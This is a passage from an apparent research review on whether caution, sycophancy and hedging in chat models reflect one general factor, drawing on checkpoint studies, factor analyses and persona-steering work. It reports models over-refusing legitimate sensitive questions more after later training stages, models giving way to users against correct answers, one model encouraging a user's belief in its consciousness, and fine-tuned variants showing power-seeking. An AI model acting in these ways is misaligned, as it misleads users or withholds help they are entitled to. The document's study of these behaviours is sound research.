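Extra checkpoints can't replace extra lineages, because twenty checkpoints from one training run describe that run very precisely but give little idea of what another developer's recipe would do. If the slopes vary between lineages with a standard deviation of 0.5 around an average of 0.3, a study would need about 22 independent lineages to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, even if it measured each slope perfectly.

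### Shifts in proportion to the loadings

A factor score is a weighted sum, so it can rise while some of the behaviours fall. A rising score is therefore not enough to support the claim that training raises the factor. The one-factor model, x_j = λ_j η + ε_j, gives a stricter test. If training raises the factor η by δ and changes nothing else, each indicator x_j must rise by λ_j δ, so the shifts must be proportional to the loadings λ_j.

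| | Caution | Deference | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shifts that fit a rise of 1 in the factor | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shifts that do not fit | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

All the shifts are in standard deviations across finished models. In the last row, caution rises just as much as a one-unit increase in the factor would predict, but deference hardly moves and hedging falls. The value of δ that comes closest to fitting this row is

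δ = Σ(λ_j × shift_j) / Σλ_j² = 0.58 / 1.16 = 0.50

The shifts in individual behaviours are evidence against the factor tracking post-training, although the estimated factor's rise of 0.50 standard deviations could look like support on its own. That rise predicts shifts of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the behaviours, but the observed shifts differ from these predictions by 0.4, −0.2 and −0.5.

Those misses could be due to chance, depending on how precisely the study measured the shifts. If each shift has a standard error of 0.15 and the errors are independent, the sum of the squared misses divided by the squared standard error is 0.45 / 0.0225 = 20. That is well above the 5% threshold of 6.0, so the test rejects the single factor. With standard errors of 0.30, the total is only 5.0, and the test would not reject the single factor even though one of the three behaviours moves the wrong way.

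The test is more informative when each behaviour has several indicators. If scores on all three caution tests rise more than their general loadings predict, while scores on the other tests match the predictions, training probably also raised a group factor for caution. If only one caution score rises, the training may have specifically covered that kind of prompt.

The test assumes that the factor means the same thing before and after training, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Each indicator must keep its loading, and a model at a given level of the factor must have the same expected score at every stage. Suppose an indicator of hedging counts "maybe" and "perhaps", and fine-tuning teaches a model to write "it depends" instead. The score would fall even though the model hedges as much as before. Researchers can check the assumption by estimating the loadings separately for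 early and late checkpoints, but this requires dozens of lineages at each stage.

### Refusal across training stages

Part of the evidence on caution comes from *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, in which Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 questions about values, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Of these, 29 were on topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and the acceptance of gay people, and 47 were on harmless matters such as the importance of family. A model refused a question if it declined to choose an answer from the scale. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones.

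The comparison between stages covers only two families, OLMo-3 and Tülu-3. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, the refusal rate for sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after the final reinforcement learning. In both families, the gap between refusal rates for sensitive and harmless questions widened at each stage. The gap correlated only weakly with model size (0.17 across 17 models).

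This steady rise differs from the earlier result for harmful requests, where Olmo 3 models became no safer in the stages after supervised fine-tuning. The later stages seem to have made the models refuse more sensitive but legitimate questions without refusing more harmful requests. If so, scores on even two tests of caution did not rise together. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a model that already refuses 97% of harmful requests can hardly refuse more.

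More post-training does not always mean more refusals. GPT-5, one of the 26 models, refused sensitive questions barely more often than harmless ones, and it gave the most accurate answers on the sensitive topics. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of GPT-5's post-training, but the model probably had at least as much as a small open model.

A study of safety training comes closer to varying the amount of post-training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. With more training steps, the models refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones that looked harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python process. By the end, the two larger models refused over 90% of harmful requests, and refusals of the harmless lookalikes exceeded 20%.

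Lu and colleagues attribute the joint rise to how similar harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes are inside the model. A training step on one prompt changes the response to another in rough proportion to this similarity, which they estimate from the model's gradients. The similarity between the two kinds of prompt stayed high throughout the safety training, which could help explain why refusals of the two correlate so strongly across finished models.

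But when the researchers first trained the models to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, the same safety training produced fewer over-refusals while still teaching the models to refuse harmful requests. The study therefore supports the idea that more safety training makes models more cautious, but how far that caution spreads to harmless requests depends on the content of earlier training. The study did not measure deference or hedging.

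### When sycophancy arises

Two studies from late 2026 measured sycophancy at many training checkpoints. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three open model families with three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer when a user disputes it, and the Perez benchmark measures agreement with the user's stated opinions. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, which includes validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct guidance. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

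| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
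| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The study's main conclusion is that preference training, which is usually blamed for sycophancy, is not its main source. After supervised fine-tuning, every score was at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

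The table is also hard to reconcile with a general factor that includes deference. From base to final model, the Perez and ELEPHANT scores rose in all three families, while the SycEval scores fell in all three. If all three benchmarks had positive loadings, an upward shift in a single factor could not produce this pattern. Base models' scores are less trustworthy, because some of their answers were incoherent. But the families also differed in how scores changed from supervised fine-tuning to the final model. All three scores rose in OLMo 3 and all three fell in SmolLM3, although two of those falls were small.

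The number of training examples in each stage doesn't explain the changes well. Supervised fine-tuning used about 43 times as many examples as preference training in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. These ratios fit the large early changes on ELEPHANT. However, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 8.0 points in supervised fine-tuning, 2.2 in preference training and 11.7 in the final reinforcement learning stage. That final stage rewards answers that a program can check and has no obvious connection with political or philosophical opinions.

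Huang and Cai tested far more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They showed each checkpoint a short moral story, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. They measured yielding by how much the opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict, compared with the neutral remark.

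In most lineages, the models already yielded before post-training. For OLMo-3 7B, the measure jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training. But in Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Between the base and the finished model, the measure typically moved up or down by 0.11. Of the two finished models trained from the same OLMo-3 7B base, the reasoning version yielded more than the base and the ordinary chat version yielded less.

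The average slope across these lineages could be close to zero even if post-training has large effects, because positive and negative slopes can cancel out. Slopes are therefore worth reporting for each lineage, to distinguish this case from one in which post-training has no effect.

Huang and Cai also give a reason to doubt that a sycophancy score means the same thing at every stage. After accounting for verdicts that changed without any pressure, they tested how well a checkpoint's item-by-item pattern of yielding predicted the finished model's. Across 29 lineages, the base model's pattern typically reduced the remaining prediction error by only 3%. For Tülu-3 8B, the pattern from its own checkpoint after preference training reduced it by 85%, while the pattern from a model that another team had trained from the same base reduced it by 19%. A base model and its finished version can therefore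 yield equally often but on different questions.

Whether a model changes its answer also depends on how firmly it held that answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* separates this firmness from the influence of the user's claim. For example, if a model's correct answer leads a wrong one by 1.5 on the log-odds scale, and a user's suggestion shifts the balance by 2 toward the wrong one, the model changes its answer. If post-training raises the lead to 3, the same suggestion no longer changes the answer, though its influence is unchanged. Post-training did make models firmer, so part of the fall in the SycEval scores could reflect greater firmness rather than less deference.

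This study found that post-training made models more likely to give way to a plain objection, at every level of firmness. SycEval found the opposite trend, perhaps because its rebuttals escalate to justifications and citations, which could sway a base model even if a bare "are you sure?" doesn't.

Blank and colleagues' results differ from those in *Don't Blame The Preferences* in a similar way. They found that preference training raised the rate at which OLMo-3 7B dropped correct answers from 12% to 32%, whereas on SycEval the same stage added only 3.3 points. Their test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models first answered correctly, each followed by one of 11 challenges. SycEval uses a longer sequence of rebuttals, and the model already changed its answer in 60% of cases before preference training, which may have left less room for an increase.

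Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model with different pairs of teachers, one writing the preferred answers and one the rejected ones. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' sycophancy, which is more useful for the causal claim than the rise alone. Only 4% of the original training pairs were conversations with several turns, and none showed a model giving way on a fact. The trait seems to have spread through small differences across the whole dataset, so even a careful count of sycophantic examples would have missed it.

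### Reducing sycophancy without raising refusal

A direct way to test whether two behaviours move together is to change one and measure the other. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* did this with three Qwen3.5 base models, training each on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary examples. In some versions, the researchers also added a pattern linked with sycophancy to the network's internal activity during training, so the weights had to change less to produce the behaviour. They removed the pattern before testing.

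The method reduced sycophancy but had no consistent effect on refusal. Compared with ordinary training on the same answers, it lowered sycophancy by 43.0 percentage points in the smallest model, but also lowered the refusal rate on 296 harmful requests by 7.1 points. In the largest model, sycophancy was 53.5 points lower and the refusal rate was 1.7 points higher. Adding the opposite pattern raised sycophancy in all three models and changed refusal rates little.

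If one factor linked the two behaviours, changes this large in sycophancy should have moved refusal in a consistent direction. The small gains in refusal may not have come from lower sycophancy, since adding random patterns sometimes raised refusal by as much.

Refusals did recover when the harmful requests came with praise or emotional pressure. Compared with ordinary sycophancy training, selected versions refused 17.6 points more often in the smallest model, 14.5 in the middle one and 26.4 in the largest. But both deference and caution affect how a model responds to a pressured request, so a less deferential model should refuse more often even if its caution hasn't changed. The earlier finding that sycophancy training weakened refusals under pressure has the same limitation. For plain requests, this experiment suggests the two behaviours are largely separate.

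### Hedging

There is less evidence on hedging, but it probably rises when a base model becomes a chat model. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) counted the words and phrases models used to express confidence or doubt when answering the same questions. Base models used significantly fewer of them than instruction-tuned models. However, base models may also explain their answers less, which leaves fewer places for such phrases.

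ELEPHANT is unusual in measuring both hedging and deference in the same checkpoints: it tracks how often a model avoids giving direct guidance and how often it validates users' feelings. Both rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning in all three model families in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, as we would expect if there were an assistant-style factor. But the same AI judge scored both on the same answers, and a warm, wordy style could raise both scores without any deeper connection between the two behaviours.

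Later training can increase or reduce hedging. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) counted expressions of uncertainty such as "wait" and "maybe" in models' reasoning. One reinforcement learning method made the counts far more variable than in the starting model. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, kept them consistently low. This is only indirect evidence, because doubt during reasoning isn't the same as hedging in an answer.

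Han's experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it held the prompts, the amount of data and the training method constant. Han trained some versions of the model to imitate short, plain answers and control versions to imitate the original long ones. Han then asked questions about people that the text did not give enough information to answer, so the right response was "unknown". The short-answer versions gave a definite answer 0.82 percentage points more often than the starting model, and the control versions did so 1.53 points less often. Both effects are small, but they went in opposite directions after the same amount of training.

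Training on short answers had a much larger effect on warnings. Mentions of risk in answers about investments, such as the chance of losing the original sum, fell by about 22 points, mostly because the answers were shorter. When Han told the starting model and the trained one to write equally long answers, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 characters or more and vanished at 200 or fewer. A hedging indicator that doesn't account for length will therefore partly measure how much a model writes.

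Further training on 1,076 examples with risk warnings raised the rate by 60 to 82 points at every length. These results come from one model, and Han could not confirm afterwards that each set of investment answers came from the intended version.

### Risk attitudes

A taste for safe choices is a form of caution that researchers can measure without any refusals. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. They modelled the value of an investment as

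V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation of the return, and β is the model's risk aversion. All 12 models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Given a choice between an expected return of 8% with a standard deviation of 15% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 35%, a model prefers the safer investment if β is above about 0.0037. Ministral 3 8B would therefore tend to choose the safer investment, and Qwen3 8B the riskier one.

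The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose risk aversion started at about 0.009, to reach a chosen level. A target of 0.0001 produced a value of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456. Both targets lie outside the 95% intervals, contrary to what Buchanan and Foster report, because the standard errors are very small, but the misses are too small to matter in practice. In both cases, more training made the model less risk averse because the researchers had chosen a target below its starting point.

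Risk attitudes may not be comparable between training stages. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fitted standard economic models of choice to pre-trained, instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained language models. The economic models fitted the instruction-tuned group best, while the other two groups often made more complex or inconsistent choices. A single risk-aversion score therefore describes some stages better than others, and a change in the score between stages may partly reflect a change in how well the economic model fits.

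### Models that become less human-like

The broadest evidence that post-training has a general effect on behaviour comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected records of psychological experiments with 208,021 people and almost 26 million responses, then measured how much probability each language model gave to those responses.

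Post-trained models predicted people's behaviour less accurately than their own base models did in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision. It appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in those on language and reasoning. The researchers checked whether the effect arose because post-trained models were more deterministic than people, and found that this could not fully explain it.

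The gap between base and instruction-tuned models also grew over four generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and finally 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This suggests that more post-training widens the gap, but Binz and colleagues did not measure how much post-training each generation received. The base models also improved over the same period, so the later chat models had more room to score below them.

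Fit to human behaviour, like other measures of distance from the base model, does not distinguish between different kinds of change. One model could become less human-like by refusing ordinary questions, and another by answering everything without hesitation. Further training can also increase the fit. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of earlier experiments, predicted people's behaviour better than its starting model by 0.28 standard deviations, even on tasks it had not seen.

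Plisiecki and colleagues cite this work to support their conjecture that post-training produces the main component in models' questionnaire answers. They suggest that companies train models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. Such training would fit a component that separates models that claim feelings and admit to unflattering things from models that do neither. They acknowledge that models from the same company differ widely, which makes it doubtful that developers aim for a particular position on the component. They propose testing the idea on open models with saved checkpoints.

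Binz and colleagues' results are compatible with the conjecture but don't test it, because models can become less humanlike in general without moving along that component. A direct test would be to give the questionnaires to each checkpoint in many model lineages. If post-training creates the component, base models should differ little along it, and the differences should grow at later stages. If base models already differ along it as much as chat models do, the component must originate before post-training. Base models may not reliably answer with a number, but researchers could read the probabilities the models assign to the numbers on the scale, much as Buchanan and Foster did with investment choices.

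### A study that would test the link

None of the factor analyses described so far relates models' scores on a behavioural factor to a measure of post-training. Zhao and colleagues' correlations with release date come closest, but newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides post-training.

A study could fill this gap in three steps. The first would be to estimate the loadings from finished models, using the nine tests of caution, deference and hedging proposed earlier. These models should not share a lineage with the checkpoints, so that the same data don't both define the factor and test it.

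The researchers would then run the same nine tests on every public checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, using the same prompt format. They would estimate how much each test's score shifts at each stage and compare the shifts with the loadings. Huang and Cai's 30 lineages show that enough checkpoints exist for this, but they come from only ten model families, so fewer than 22 are independent. The main analysis should leave out base models, and a separate analysis should check whether including them changes the result.

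Researchers can't use public checkpoints to separate the effect of the amount of post-training from that of its content, because developers change both at once. The last step would therefore be an experiment in which the researchers train versions of one fine-tuned checkpoint on a quarter, a half and all of the same preference data, with at least three runs of each. Other versions would use all the data, but with every pair about refusals replaced by an unrelated pair, or with the labels reversed, as in Blank and colleagues' study.

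If the amount of training drives the factor, scores on all nine tests should rise with the amount of data, in proportion to their loadings, and removing the pairs about refusals should make little difference. If the content of the data drives the behaviours, removing those pairs should limit the rise only in caution, and reversing the labels should make many of the scores fall instead of rise.

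## Deciding what a general factor means

Suppose a study found that tests of caution, deference and hedging all correlate positively across chat models, and that one factor fits the correlations well. The structural claim would then look strong, but it would still be unclear what the factor is. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes between a general factor that summarises correlations and one that causes them. Factor analysis can establish only the summary, because one factor can fit the correlations well even if no single thing causes them.

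Psychologists have worked out two ways in which tests can correlate like this without a common cause.

### Overlapping habits

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to produce scores that seemed to contain a general factor but did not. Thomson and some students threw 145 dice once for each of 36 imaginary boys. Each of ten imaginary tests counted its own selection of the dice, and a boy's score on a test was the total of those dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 each counted towards two to five.

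If two tests count n₁ and n₂ dice and have s of them in common, their expected correlation is

r = s / √(n₁ n₂)

Two of Thomson's tests counted 20 and 21 dice, with 5 in common, so they should correlate at 0.24. The scores passed the criterion that Spearman was then using to detect a general factor. Thomson also calculated the correlations for ten tests that did have a general factor, because they all shared 19 dice. The two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average. Telling them apart would take over 1,000 test-takers, and the largest behavioural study of chat models described earlier had 192. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not show whether general ability existed.

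The same thing could happen with chat models. Suppose that four tests measure refusals, safe choices, giving way to users and hedging. Each score is the sum of six independent habits, and each pair of tests shares two habits that affect no other test. For example, refusals and hedging might both depend on how readily a model identifies what could go wrong, while hedging and giving way might both depend on how much it avoids contradicting people. All six correlations between the tests are then 2/6 = 0.33. A single factor with loadings of 0.58 reproduces them exactly, although no habit affects more than two tests.

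Thomson arranged the overlaps by hand, but they can also arise by chance. *A gaggle of g's* describes how the dice experiment grew into a theory that each test samples from a pool of small mental elements, or bonds. If a test draws at random on a share p of a large pool, its loading on the apparent general factor is √p. A refusal test that draws on 64% of a model's habits and a hedging test that draws on 25% would load 0.8 and 0.5, and correlate at 0.40. A real common cause with those loadings would produce the same correlation. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that a modern version of the theory is also statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though it implies something very different about the brain.

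Critics of the sampling theory object that some very narrow ability tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Chat models can be checked for the same problem. A count of words such as "perhaps" presumably depends on only a few habits, so a loading of 0.8 for that count would be hard to explain by sampling.

### Behaviours that strengthen one another

Van der Maas and colleagues took their own explanation from ecology. Imagine a survey which finds that lakes with cleaner water also have more fish and a greater variety of plants. Biologists don't need a hidden "lake factor" to explain this, because the parts of an ecosystem support one another. In the same way, a better memory might help a child learn language, and better language might help the child remember. The researchers call this mutualism and describe the growth of each ability x_i as

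dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i / K_i) + a_i x_i Σ M_ij x_j / K_i

Here a_i is the ability's speed of growth, K_i is the level it would reach alone, and M_ij is how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, whose limits K were uncorrelated, and set every M to 0.05. The finished abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. The results were almost the same in another simulation, where the abilities did not help one another but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if a general factor set them. Mutualism can also produce apparent group factors. When abilities helped others in their own group more than those outside it, the data fitted a bifactor model, with four group factors and a general factor, so a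 good bifactor fit is not evidence against mutualism.

In chat models, this growth would take place during training. Learning to refuse might make a model more inclined to add warnings, and vice versa. Suppose developers' efforts set unrelated limits of equal variance on caution, deference and hedging, and each behaviour gains 0.2 for every unit of each of the other two. After training, the behaviours correlate at 0.5. Two models could have the same high total for different reasons, one because of heavy refusal training and the other because its developer taught it to qualify its answers.

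In this example, refusal training that raises caution by 1 raises deference and hedging by 0.25 each. A general factor could produce the same shifts if the training raised both the factor and something specific to caution, so it helps to follow the behaviours over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them twice, about 18 months apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary, which mutualism predicts and a general factor does not.

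The equivalent test for chat models would be whether checkpoints that hedge more gain more caution in the next stage of training. Mutualism also requires behaviours to mostly reinforce one another. The earlier finding that sycophancy training weakens refusals under pressure is a problem for mutualism, because one behaviour seems to suppress another.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI raises the same question about ability benchmarks, where one dimension also dominates. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers must work on each one separately, which they do because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

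Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the strength in software had lasted into recent models. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored within one point of their overall level in the subject. Gains in general ability could have improved their mathematics, or Anthropic could have worked on mathematics too.

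Unequal priorities could also change the correlations over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the first component from models' benchmark scores and examined what remained. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but at only 0.13 among those from the next six months. The study attributes the change to developers beginning to specialise, but both samples are small and this is one pair out of ten. It also treats the many negative correlations that remained as a sign of specialisation, although removing the first component from five equally weighted tests makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

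In the deep world, a general factor in behaviour would reflect a single assistant character, which post-training strengthens or weakens as a whole. In the contingent world, separate teams at a company might work on refusals, following instructions and expressing uncertainty. These behaviours would still correlate if companies that spend heavily on one also spend heavily on the others. The contingent world fits the stage-by-stage evidence better, since some behaviours rose while others fell.

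### Four explanations and how to separate them

A general factor across chat models could also come from copying. Suppose one widely copied model is cautious and hedges often, another does neither, and dozens of newer models are trained on the outputs of one or the other. Each newer model picks up both behaviours or neither, so caution and hedging will correlate strongly across the sample. But the correlation comes from only two original models, in which the behaviours may have occurred together by chance.

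*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* shows that a model can pick up another model's habits by training on its ordinary answers. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on answers from a different teacher model, and did not select the answers to show any particular trait. They then compared the changes in each copy's traits with the differences between its teacher and the original Llama. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini, but 0.38 for a Nemotron model, which was no better than chance. Training on another model's answers can therefore transmit a general profile, though not reliably.

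The remaining explanation is a shared judge or scoring rule, whose bias can create a general factor on its own, as described earlier.

| Explanation | Why the behaviours correlate | Prediction that the others do not share |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant character | Post-training strengthens a character that has all three behaviours | Weakening the character, with training data that contain none of the three, lowers all three in proportion to their loadings |
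| Separate training | Developers who work hard on one behaviour also work hard on the others | A behaviour that no developer trains for is unrelated to the factor |
| Copying | Many models inherit the habits of a few | The factor disappears when the sample has only one model per source of copied outputs |
| Shared judge | One grader's taste affects every score | The factor disappears when different judges, or none, score each behaviour |

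More than one of these explanations could be true. For instance, one company might train a single character very thoroughly and others then copy it. In that case, restricting the sample to one model per source would weaken the factor without removing it.

The prediction about untrained behaviours resembles a test Epoch AI proposes for abilities, in which researchers find a benchmark for something unusual and see whether scores on it follow the general dimension. To test behaviour in a similar way, researchers could ask models to name a boat and count how often each picks the plainest name. If a cautious, deferential character shapes everything a model does, models that score high on the factor should choose the plainest name more often. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

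### Differences between models and within one model

Evidence for a single character often comes from within one model, so it does not describe differences between models. In *Stable Personas* (2026), for example, researchers told several models to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD traits. The assigned person explained 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-reports, and the choice of model explained 0.3%. The first figure is so high partly because the researchers assigned very different people, but each model could still vary widely on a dimension where the models hardly differed.

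Correlations within a model can also differ from correlations across models. Suppose every model refuses and hedges more when a request looks risky. Refusals and hedges will then rise and fall together within each model. But if all the models react to risk equally strongly, this gives no reason to expect the model that refuses most on average to hedge the most.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides the best evidence for an assistant character inside models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues told three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to each play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per character. They discarded answers that were out of character and averaged the network's internal activity over the rest. This gave at least one vector, a long list of numbers, for nearly every character. They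 then ran a principal component analysis on these vectors.

The first component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to ones such as an evaluator or a reviewer. The models' default assistant lay near the evaluator's end, about 3% of the range from the extreme. On the other leading components it was somewhere in the middle. The characters fell in nearly the same order along the first component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. However, explaining 70% of the variance took between 4 and 19 components, so the models distinguished characters by more than their likeness to an assistant.

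The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's average activity and that of the other characters. This direction closely matched the first component. To test what it controls, they added it to a model's activity, a technique called steering. Steering away from the assistant made models more likely to claim a human name or a birthplace. Steering towards it reduced harmful answers to prompts that told the model to play a villain. The models mostly gave harmless answers instead, so refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models.

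The axis therefore matches the hypothesised assistant style only in part. Steering towards the assistant makes answers safer, but it also makes models less willing to play assigned roles, which is a loss of deference. Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that the refusal direction lies nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis in two small models. The evidence on hedging is a single conversation that Anthropic describes, in which a user came to believe Qwen was becoming conscious. Qwen encouraged the belief, but hedged when the researchers kept its activity within the normal range on the axis.

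Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis in base models. They ran the chat version's answers through the base version of Gemma and found almost the same components. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chat model had written the text. They also steered two base models with the axis from their chat versions and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. They suggest that the assistant mostly inherits helpful human characters from pre-training and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI.

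Work on a base model's own text supports the same conclusion. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for sycophancy and three other traits from checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The traits developed at different times, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. These results don't rule out copying, because *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) warns that modern pre-training text may already include the output of aligned models.

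An axis inside each model does not imply a factor across models. Every chat model could have an Assistant Axis and the same default position on it, in which case the axis could not explain why some models refuse more than others. If other chat models are also close to the extreme, the real differences in position may be small. A factor across models could also arise without such an axis. Even if refusing, deferring and hedging had completely separate mechanisms, company policy could raise or lower all three together.

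To connect the two, researchers could measure where each open model sits on its own axis, relative to the same set of characters, and correlate those positions with the models' scores on the behavioural factor. They could use several dozen models, because three are far too few for this correlation.

### Factors among deliberately altered models

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* comes closer to a factor analysis of behaviour within a model. The researchers altered three starting models in many ways and ran a separate factor analysis on each model's variants. They measured 24 traits but included only 19 in the factor analyses.

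| Factor | Traits with the highest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), willingness to take risks (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68) |
| 3 | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

The five omitted traits were certainty, compliance with harmful requests, strict adherence to procedures, reasoning about expected value, and caring about aesthetics. The researchers left them out because they are not personality traits. Without the compliance scale and the certainty scale, which runs from hedging to overconfidence, the analysis includes neither refusal nor hedging, so it can't test for a factor behind caution, deference and hedging.

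The part it does cover counts against the hypothesis. Sycophancy and willingness to take risks both load strongly and positively on the first factor, so variants that deferred more to users tended to be less cautious. The analysis used a varimax rotation, which would have hidden any general factor above the three factors. The factors also partly reflect which traits the researchers chose to alter.

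Other results from the study do include the omitted traits. Fine-tuning models to be more certain made them less agreeable, by about 2.2 standard deviations of the scores on individual prompts. If agreeableness resembles deference, this fits an assistant style, because hedging and deference fell together. But fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, so models became less cautious as they became more cooperative.

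Whichever trait the researchers fine-tuned for, Qwen3.5-9B tended to refuse fewer harmful requests, show less care for the user and claim more often to be sentient. Across the 24 traits, the average change correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model. This could mean that fine-tuning weakens a single assistant character, but a similar pattern could appear if the model's habits were trained separately and fine-tuning on new material weakened each of them a little.

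The behavioural factors did not match directions inside the network very well either. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers found six factors in behaviour and compared them with the changes that fine-tuning made to a Qwen model's internal activity. Only one of the six, empathy, appeared in those changes more clearly than expected by chance.

### What interventions add

Changing one behaviour may affect a second more than changing the second affects the first. In the same study, fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while fine-tuning for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged (−0.08). A correlation across variants would have hidden this difference because it is the same in both directions. If both kinds of training had worked mainly by moving one common factor, both traits should have shifted each time.

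Interventions can also distinguish between explanations that predict the same correlations. In the example with four tests and overlapping habits, changing one habit would affect at most two tests. Under mutualism, changing one behaviour would gradually affect the others as training continued. If a single character were responsible, changing that character would affect all the behaviours at once.

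However, the result depends on how researchers intervene. When the study used reinforcement learning to raise the same traits, the side effects correlated at only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning on examples. An experiment with one training method therefore can't show what happens in general when a model becomes more cautious, and it makes sense to try at least two.

An intervention also shows only what can change a behaviour, not why released models differ in it. Adding fertiliser to a lake may increase the number of fish, but two other lakes may have different numbers of fish because one is deeper.
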